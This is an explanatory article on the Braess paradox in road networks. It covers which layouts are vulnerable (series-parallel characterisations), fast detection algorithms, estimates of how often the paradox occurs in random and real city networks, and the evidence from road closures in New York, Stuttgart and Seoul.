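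The network is series-parallel if this leaves a single link from the origin to the destination. Braess's network passes the test before the new road opens:

| Step | Links left |
|---|---|
| Start | a–b, b–d, a–c, c–d |
| Skip junction b | a–d, a–c, c–d |
| Skip junction c | a–d, a–d |
| Merge the parallel links | a–d |

With the new road, three links meet at b and three at c, and no two links connect the same pair of junctions. Neither rule applies, so the network is not series-parallel.

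### Why series-parallel networks are safe

Milchtaich proved that when a network has one origin-destination pair and the cost of each link depends only on the traffic on that link, the Braess paradox can occur if and only if the network is not series-parallel.

The proof that series-parallel layouts are safe starts from a fact about flows. For any two ways of sending the same demand through a series-parallel network, there is a route on which every link carries traffic in the first pattern, and at least as much as in the second. This is obvious for a single link. If two pieces lie end to end, each has such a route, and we can join the two. If they lie side by side, at least one carries traffic in the first pattern and no less than in the second, so we take the route through that piece.

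Let the first pattern be the equilibrium with a road closed and the second the equilibrium with it open. While the road is closed, drivers use every link on the chosen route, so with separable costs the route's cost equals the equilibrium cost. After the road opens, no link on this route carries more traffic than before, so the route's cost doesn't rise. Drivers can still take this route, so the new equilibrium cost can't exceed the old one.

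In Braess's network at a demand of 6, no such route exists:

| | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow with the road closed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Flow with the road open | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Every route includes link 1 or link 5, and both carry more traffic once the road opens.

Milchtaich's theorem covers improving existing roads as well as adding new ones. If the layout is series-parallel, making any road faster can't increase the equilibrium travel time.

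### Braess's pattern in every other layout

A network of two-way streets is series-parallel exactly when no two routes use the same link in opposite directions. Even two adjacent city blocks fail this condition for drivers going from the northwest corner to the southeast corner. One route goes south along the street between the blocks, and another goes around the western block to the southern end of that street and then north along it.

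Only two streets meet at the northeast corner and only two at the southwest corner, so the reduction rules let us treat each pair as a single link. This leaves five links in the same arrangement as Braess's five, with the street between the blocks in the place of the new road.

Milchtaich proves that every two-way layout that isn't series-parallel contains this arrangement. In such a layout, one route passes some junction b before another junction c, and a second route passes c before b. If there are several such pairs, let b and c be the pair farthest apart on the second route.

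Let a be the last junction before c on the second route that is also on the first route, and let d be the first such junction after b. Because b and c are as far apart as possible, the first route passes a, b, c and d in that order. It therefore contains the stretches from a to b, b to c and c to d, which correspond to links 1, 3 and 5. The second route contains separate stretches from a to c and from b to d, which correspond to links 4 and 2.

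*Network Characterizations for Excluding Braess's Paradox* (Chen, Diao and Hu, 2016) produces the paradox on this pattern with the costs from the earlier example, in which closing the connecting road lowers the cost of a trip from 2 to 1.5. The remaining links get costs so high that nobody uses them, and a fixed cost above 2 on each is enough. All of these costs can be affine, so the same layouts are vulnerable even if only affine costs are considered.

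### Several O/D pairs

Milchtaich left open what happens with several O/D pairs, and Chen and colleagues settled it with two requirements.

The first condition is that the links on each pair's routes must form a series-parallel network. Such a network is a chain of stages that meet at the junctions every route has to pass. The second condition is that if two pairs share any link in a stage, they must share the whole stage, with the same junctions at its ends.

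The earlier example with junctions 1, 2 and 3 fails the second requirement. Drivers from 1 to 3 choose between the direct road and the route through 2, so their whole trip is a single stage. Drivers from 2 to 3 use only part of that stage. Each pair's network is series-parallel, but closing the link from 1 to 2 helps the drivers from 2 without making the others worse off. Chen and colleagues give a similar example with affine costs, in which closing one link lowers one pair's cost from 2 to 1 and leaves the other's at 2.

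Under a narrower definition, the paradox occurs only if closing links helps at least one O/D pair and harms none. Under the definition adopted at the start, it occurs whenever a new road raises the cost for some pair. The same layouts are safe under both definitions. If pairs share only whole stages, the demands alone determine how much traffic enters each stage. Each stage then behaves like a series-parallel network with one O/D pair, so a new road can't raise the cost of any stage or trip.

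If the paradox required a closure to help every pair, many more layouts would be safe. Chen and colleagues leave open which ones.

### One-way streets

Chen and colleagues proved that the same rule holds for one-way streets, even though these leave drivers with fewer routes. With one O/D pair, a network of one-way links is vulnerable exactly when it isn't series-parallel, provided that every link lies on a route from the origin to the destination that visits no junction twice.

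Links on no simple route can make a safe network look vulnerable, so they have to be removed first. Suppose link 2 in Braess's network ran from d to b instead of from b to d. The layout would look the same on a map without arrows, but no driver going from a to d would have any reason to use a link that starts at d. Without that link, drivers can go from a to c either directly or through b, and then take link 5 to d. The remaining network reduces to a single link, so the paradox can't occur.

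Finding all such links is hard in general. A link lies on a simple route if one path leads from the origin to the start of the link, another leads from its end to the destination, and the two paths share no junction. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Detecting the Possibility of Braess Paradox in Directed Graphs* (Cenciarelli, Gorla and Salvo, 2018) proves that even deciding whether a single link lies on a simple route is NP-hard.

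For this reason, Chen and colleagues thought a fast test for all one-way networks was unlikely to exist. They gave fast tests only for two-way networks and for one-way networks that we can draw without roads crossing except at junctions, which excludes many one-way networks with bridges and tunnels.

Cenciarelli and colleagues showed that there is a fast test for vulnerability. A one-way network is vulnerable exactly when it contains Braess's pattern, with one path leading from the origin to the pattern and another from the pattern to the destination. These two paths can't share junctions with each other, or with the pattern except where they join it. We can therefore test a network by searching for the pattern and its two paths, without finding every useless link.

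### Algorithms for large networks

Cenciarelli and colleagues' algorithm looks for a loop whose links all run the same way around. It examines how traffic can enter and leave the loop, and finds either Braess's pattern, which means the network is vulnerable, or a link that lies on no simple route. It deletes any such link and looks for another loop. Once no loops remain, it checks whether the network is series-parallel.

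For a network with n junctions and m links, this takes O(nm²) steps, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than nm². Matsubayashi and Saito (2023), in *A Faster Algorithm for Recognizing Directed Graphs Invulnerable to Braess's Paradox*, reduced this to O(m²), or O(km²) for k O/D pairs. Their algorithm splits the network at every junction that all routes must pass through, then splits each piece into parallel parts, and repeats. If a piece with more than one useful link can't be split, the network is vulnerable. Abe and Yamada, in *Faster algorithm for deciding the vulnerability of flow network*, also reached O(m²), by improving the 2018 algorithm. With 5,000 junctions and 10,000 links, nm² is 500 billion and m² is 100 million.

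Two papers from 2026 update the answer when the network changes, instead of starting again. Fiorenza, Gorla and Salvo (2026), in *An Incremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox in Dynamic Nets*, handle added links. Their algorithm keeps a record of the links that lie on simple routes, which form a series-parallel network as long as the layout is safe. A new link can have no effect, fit into this structure or break it. All three happen if we build Braess's network one link at a time:

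| Link added | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | Together they form the first route |
| 4 | None, because c is still a dead end |
| 5 | Links 4 and 5 form a second route beside the first |
| 3 | The network is no longer series-parallel, so it is vulnerable |

Adding link 5 also makes link 4 useful. The algorithm therefore has to check the new link together with any unused links connected to it, so one addition can take a long time. But a link can become useful only once while the network grows, so the algorithm averages O(m) steps per link over many additions.

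*A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox in Dynamic Nets* (Fiorenza, Gorla and Salvo, 2026) achieves the same average for removed links. A link that lies on no simple route stays useless when other links are removed, so the algorithm never has to examine it again. Keeping the average this low when a city both adds and removes links remains an open problem.

A misprint in the background sections of both papers reverses the criterion, so that a network whose links all lie on simple routes is said to be vulnerable if and only if it is series-parallel. It is vulnerable if and only if it is *not* series-parallel, as both introductions correctly state.

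### When a layout is not vulnerable

If a layout is not vulnerable, no new road within it can raise anyone's equilibrium cost, whatever the demand. The planner needs no traffic counts, forecasts or fitted cost curves to know this. The test for vulnerability applies to the layout that includes the proposed road.

The guarantee requires separable costs. In an earlier example with two roads side by side, about the simplest series-parallel layout, opening the second road slowed everyone down because its traffic delayed traffic on the first.

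The guarantee for series-parallel networks also requires a route's cost to be the sum of its links' costs. In Milchtaich's example of a weekend with two beaches, entry fees can't help everyone, but a toll of 1.5 on people who visit the North Beach twice can. Nobody then goes there twice, half the visitors are at each beach each day, and everyone's cost falls from 4 to 3.5. On a road network, banning a turn from one link into another has the same effect. So even with a series-parallel layout, a turn ban could shorten everyone's trip, and lifting one could lengthen it.

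Finally, all travellers must have the same costs. Suppose half the visitors had to pay a large toll at the North Beach on Saturday and the other half on Sunday. Each group would avoid the beach on its expensive day, and everyone's cost would again fall to 3.5. Milchtaich proves that when travellers' costs can differ, a two-way layout is safe only if every route has a link that no other route uses. The beach network does not meet this condition because each of its four links belongs to two routes.

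### When a layout is vulnerable

A layout is vulnerable if a new road could do harm under some costs and demands, but those costs and demands may never occur. Braess's own network is vulnerable, but the new road does harm only at intermediate demands. With some other cost slopes on the four old links, it does no harm at any demand.

Some cost functions rule out the paradox on every layout with one O/D pair. Milchtaich notes that if each link's cost is a constant times the same power of its flow, the equilibrium is already the system optimum, so closing roads can't help. Real roads don't meet this condition, because they take time to drive even when empty.

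The result also applies to the layout as a whole, so it can't show whether adding a particular road to a vulnerable layout would help or do harm. The layout stays vulnerable whatever links are added, since the new links could be so slow that nobody uses them. Removing enough links makes a layout safe, but Fiorenza and colleagues conjecture that finding the smallest set of links to remove is NP-hard.

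Most city networks are probably vulnerable. Two adjacent city blocks can be enough for a single O/D pair, as shown above, and one block is enough when there are several pairs. Suppose some drivers go from one corner of a block to the opposite corner, by either of two ways around it, while others start at a corner in between and drive along one side to the same destination. The two groups share only part of a stage, as in the example with three junctions.

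If people travel between all the junctions of a two-way network, Chen and colleagues' requirements rule out every loop through three or more junctions, because trips between different points on such a loop share the whole loop but enter and leave it at different junctions. A town with a ring road would therefore fail the requirements. A valley with one main road and dead-end side roads would meet them, even with a second road beside part of the main one, as long as no junctions lay along either road on that stretch.

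### Limits on the harm from one road

For a single O/D pair, a planner can learn more about an individual road from the shape of the network. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Lin and colleagues (2011) that limits how much closing a set of links can reduce the equilibrium cost. The limit depends on the links in the set that touch neither the origin nor the destination. If at most c of these links can be chosen without any two sharing a junction, the closure can divide the cost by at most 1 + c.

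For one link, c is at most 1, so opening a single road can at most double the equilibrium cost. If the road starts at the origin or ends at the destination, c is 0 and the road can't raise the cost. Dafermos and Nagurney's corollary ruled out harm only for a new route that shares no link with the old ones, whereas this result also covers roads whose traffic goes on to use old links. In Braess's network, every link except the new road touches a or d, so only the new road can do harm.

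No such limit holds once there are two O/D pairs. Lin and colleagues found networks in which opening one link multiplies both pairs' costs by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

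## How often the paradox occurs across networks

Most city layouts are vulnerable to the paradox, so a planner can rarely tell from the network's shape whether a proposed road will do harm. A planner without good data on demand and costs might look up how often the paradox occurs in general. It might be safe to ignore if it occurred in one network in a thousand, but every new road would need a test if it occurred in half of them. Published figures range from well under 1% to near certainty, mostly because the studies measure different things.

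### Even odds

Steinberg and Zangwill concluded from their formula for adding one route that the paradox is "about as likely to occur as not occur". In Braess's layout, when all three routes carry traffic, the new road does harm if the product of the slopes of links 1 and 5 is larger than the product of the slopes of links 2 and 4. If we draw all four slopes independently from the same distribution, either product is equally likely to be larger, so the road does harm half the time.

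This calculation assumes that no link tends to be steeper than another. Braess's own network doesn't fit that assumption, because its short links clog quickly and its long ones hardly clog. Suppose a planner knows only that the two steep slopes lie between 5 and 15 and the two gentle ones between 0.5 and 1.5. The product of the steep slopes is at least 25 and that of the gentle ones at most 2.25, so the first product is always larger. The chance of harm is then 100% instead of 50%, as long as all three routes stay in use.

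The symmetry also depends on the network's layout. In a series-parallel network with one origin-destination pair and separable costs, the chance of the paradox is zero for every distribution of slopes.

### Random costs on Braess's layout

Zverovich estimated how often the paradox occurs by drawing fixed costs and slopes at random for all five links, up to a million times for each choice of distribution. A draw counted if the new road would do harm at some level of demand. With fixed costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paradox occurred in 5% of draws. With a distribution chosen to resemble British motorways and main roads, it occurred in 6%. The highest figure, 14%, came from an extremely skewed distribution.

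These figures are far below 50% because most random roads don't make useful shortcuts. The new route is the quickest on empty roads only if links 3 and 5 together have a lower fixed cost than link 2, and links 1 and 3 together have a lower fixed cost than link 4. With evenly spread fixed costs, only 5% of draws meet both requirements. Half of those do harm at some demand, which matches the even chance. The other harmful draws are networks where the new route is at first quicker than one old route but not the other.

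The same set of draws therefore gives very different frequencies, depending on which roads we count:

| Roads counted | Share that do harm at some demand |
|---|---|
| All roads drawn | 5% |
| Roads that carry traffic at some demand | about 9% |
| Roads that create the quickest route on an empty network | 50% |

The middle row follows from the rule about products. In half of all draws, links 2 and 4 have the larger product, and the new road attracts traffic at high enough demand but never does harm. In the other half, if the new road attracts traffic at any demand, it also does harm at some demand. This happens in 5% of all draws. In the remaining 45%, the road stays empty at every demand.

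Planners avoid roads that nobody would use and look for ones that create a quick route, so the bottom row is more relevant than the top one. They may also compare travel times before building and reject some harmful roads, which would make the paradox less common among the roads that cities build.

Zverovich leaves open how often adding one link to a large network causes the paradox, but expects it to be rare. In one calculation, each of the five links is replaced by a chain of eight motorway sections, and the share of draws in which the new link does harm falls to 0.06%. The connecting road is then about as long as each of the other four links, and all the chains have similar fixed travel times, so travelling over two chains is almost never quicker than travelling over one.

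The paradox is far more common when the connecting road is short. If that road had no fixed cost, the new route would be the quickest on empty roads in a quarter of draws, however many sections the other links had. The paradox would occur at some level of demand in half of those draws, so its frequency would be at least 12.5%, more than 200 times the figure for a long connecting road.

### Large random networks

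In 2006, Valiant and Roughgarden proved that the paradox is almost certain in one kind of large random network. In their model, every pair of junctions is equally likely to be linked, each link has an affine cost function with a random intercept and slope, and all traffic goes from one origin to one destination. As the number of junctions grows, it becomes almost certain that, at some level of demand, closing some set of links would lower the equilibrium cost by a constant factor.

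A constant factor means that the gain doesn't shrink to zero as the network grows. With affine costs, the gain is at most a quarter of the original cost. When delay grows with up to the fourth power of flow, *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives a limit on the inefficiency of equilibrium that allows a gain of about 53%. Both limits are for the worst possible network, so the gain in a typical network may be smaller.

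The proof works because the middle of such a network takes almost no time to cross, so most of the delay comes from links that touch the origin or the destination. Chung, Young and Zhao explain in *Braess's Paradox in Expanders* that the whole network then behaves like Braess's example with a connecting road that takes no time to cross. To reduce the delay, the proof divides the other junctions into groups and closes every link between different groups. Drivers who leave the origin on a link that clogs quickly then have to reach the destination on one that clogs slowly, or the reverse. With two groups of equal size, this would close about half of the links in the middle of the network, so we can infer little from the theorem about adding or removing one road.

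The theorem also lets us choose the demand after seeing the network. In *Resolving Braess's Paradox in Random Networks* (2016), Fotakis, Kaporis and colleagues describe the traffic as "adversarial and selected" to produce the paradox. Chung and colleagues find that a suitable demand is roughly proportional to the number of links at the origin. Braess's network also has a demand at which closing a road helps everyone, but closing the same road harms drivers at a demand of 2 and changes nothing at 10. Fotakis and colleagues credit Roughgarden with asking what happens when demand is random too.

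The original theorem applies only to dense networks. In a network of 10,000 junctions, each would need links to well over 100 others. Chung and Young later reduced the required number of links to a multiple of the logarithm of the number of junctions. For 10,000 junctions, that logarithm is about 9. Chung, Young and Zhao then extended the result to many expanders, networks in which any group of up to about half the junctions has many neighbours outside the group. Their version allows curved costs and very unequal numbers of links per junction, but the origin and destination must have about the same number of links.

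Their examples of expanders include the internet and the power grid. Street grids are different. In a square grid of 10,000 junctions, the western half has 5,000 junctions but only 100 neighbours in the eastern half, and the proportion gets smaller as the grid grows. The theorem also requires every junction to have more than four neighbours, so a network with even one ordinary crossroads doesn't meet its conditions. The paradox may still be common in street grids, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

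These proofs show that harmful sets of links almost certainly exist in certain random networks, but they don't identify the best set to close. Fotakis and colleagues give a method that finds a nearly optimal set for many of these networks. The method runs quickly if demand is low and junctions have few links on average, although the problem is hard for networks in general.

*Nonlocal failures in complex supply networks by single link additions* (2013) counts individual harmful links instead of sets of links. It starts from regular rings and square grids, rewires some links at random and averages the results over 100 networks of each kind. The chance that a link causes the paradox depends little on the layout and increases with network size. This seems to conflict with Zverovich's expectation, but the study concerns supply networks, not drivers choosing routes, and doesn't use travel time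 to identify harmful links.

### Tests on city networks

In the thesis *The Use of Braess's Paradox for Urban Planning*, Xia (2020) closed one link at a time in a computer model of downtown Seattle and recalculated the equilibrium. The model has 917 links, 570 junctions and 18,293 O/D pairs, with a single set of demands. Total travel time, as Xia measures it, fell in 34.1% of the closures. Xia identifies 44 links, or 4.8%, as cases of the paradox.

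Neither percentage reliably measures how often the paradox occurs. Xia counted a link as a case only if its closure was among the 5% of closures that reduced the total most, so the count couldn't exceed about 46, regardless of traffic. The 34.1% is unreliable because Xia added up the travel times of all links without weighting them by traffic, so an empty street counted as much as a busy one.

This can make a useful road look harmful. Here is the same calculation for the four old links in Braess's network at a demand of 2:

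| | New road open | New road closed |
|---|---|---|
| Link 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Link 2 | 50 | 51 |
| Link 4 | 50 | 51 |
| Link 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Sum of link times | 140 | 122 |
| Each driver's trip | 52 | 61 |

Closing the road reduces the sum by 18 minutes but makes every trip 9 minutes longer. The sum includes links 2 and 4 even when nobody uses them.

The changes in Seattle were also small. The largest reduction was 1.8 minutes out of about 172.8, or 1%, and Xia acknowledges that errors in the equilibrium calculation might have affected the results. The model treats every street as two-way and leaves out Interstate 5. Xia suspects that leaving out the interstate is part of the reason most of the streets that connect to it appeared as possible cases of the paradox.

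Xia also summarises tests in other cities. An article by Baker (2009) identified at least six roads, including parts of busy streets in Boston, whose closure could reduce delays. Sun and colleagues (2015) found that most street closures in San Francisco would make little difference, but a few would reduce travel costs considerably. Fisk and Pallottino tested Winnipeg in 1981. To calculate frequencies from these findings, we would need to know how many roads each study tested and what counted as harm.

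Any estimate of how often the paradox occurs would also depend on the assumed demand. McCahill's *Efficient networks take work* describes a method from China's Southeast University that tests the removal of one or two links at a time, at several levels of demand, to find when each link becomes a problem. A city's share of harmful links could therefore change between rush hour and midday.

### Closures in New York, Stuttgart and Seoul

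The best-known evidence from real roads is weaker than the computer tests, because nobody held demand constant. On a web page last updated in 2016, the Virtual Center for Supernetworks at the University of Massachusetts Amherst calls road closures in New York and Stuttgart "real-life examples" of the paradox, but gives no traffic counts or travel times for either.

New York closed 42nd Street on Earth Day 1990, a Sunday, so a fair comparison would need measurements from other Sundays. Predictions of gridlock may also have persuaded some people not to drive. Stuttgart opened the street and later closed it, which gives two changes to compare. But without measurements of demand, we can't tell how much of the change in traffic each time came from the street.

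Seoul replaced a six-lane highway with a park. Xia, citing a textbook by Easley and Kleinberg, reports that travel times improved even though traffic flow stayed about the same. The similar flow makes a fall in demand a less likely explanation, but the same total traffic can come from different trips. Seoul also reorganised its bus network in 2004, during the same project.

A change in demand can make a harmless road look harmful. At a demand of 10 in Braess's network, nobody uses the new road and every trip takes 105 minutes. If the city closes the road and 2 units of traffic stay at home, trips take 94 minutes. The 11-minute drop comes entirely from the missing traffic.

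Xia also cites a review by Cairns and colleagues (1998), which describes more than 70 closures or traffic restrictions that led to less congestion. Estimating how often closures reduce congestion would also require counting those that didn't. Even where congestion fell, the cause may have been that some people stopped driving, rather than the paradox. A city could get better evidence by closing and reopening a road on several comparable days, and measuring the number of trips between each origin and destination and the traffic on each road.

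### Using a frequency for one road

A general frequency is only a starting point for judging a particular road, because a little information can change the estimate greatly. In Zverovich's random networks, the chance that a new road causes harm at some demand rises from 5% to 50% if the road is known to create the quickest route on an empty network. Knowing which old links have travel times that rise steeply with traffic can then move the chance close to 0% or 100%. Planners often know both facts before they have a reliable traffic matrix.

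Frequencies are more useful for deciding whether to search a whole network than for judging a particular link. If each of Seattle's 917 links had a 1% chance of being harmful, we would expect about nine harmful links. If the links were also independent of one another, the probability that at least one was harmful would be 99.99%. A search could therefore be worthwhile even though any particular link would almost certainly be harmless.
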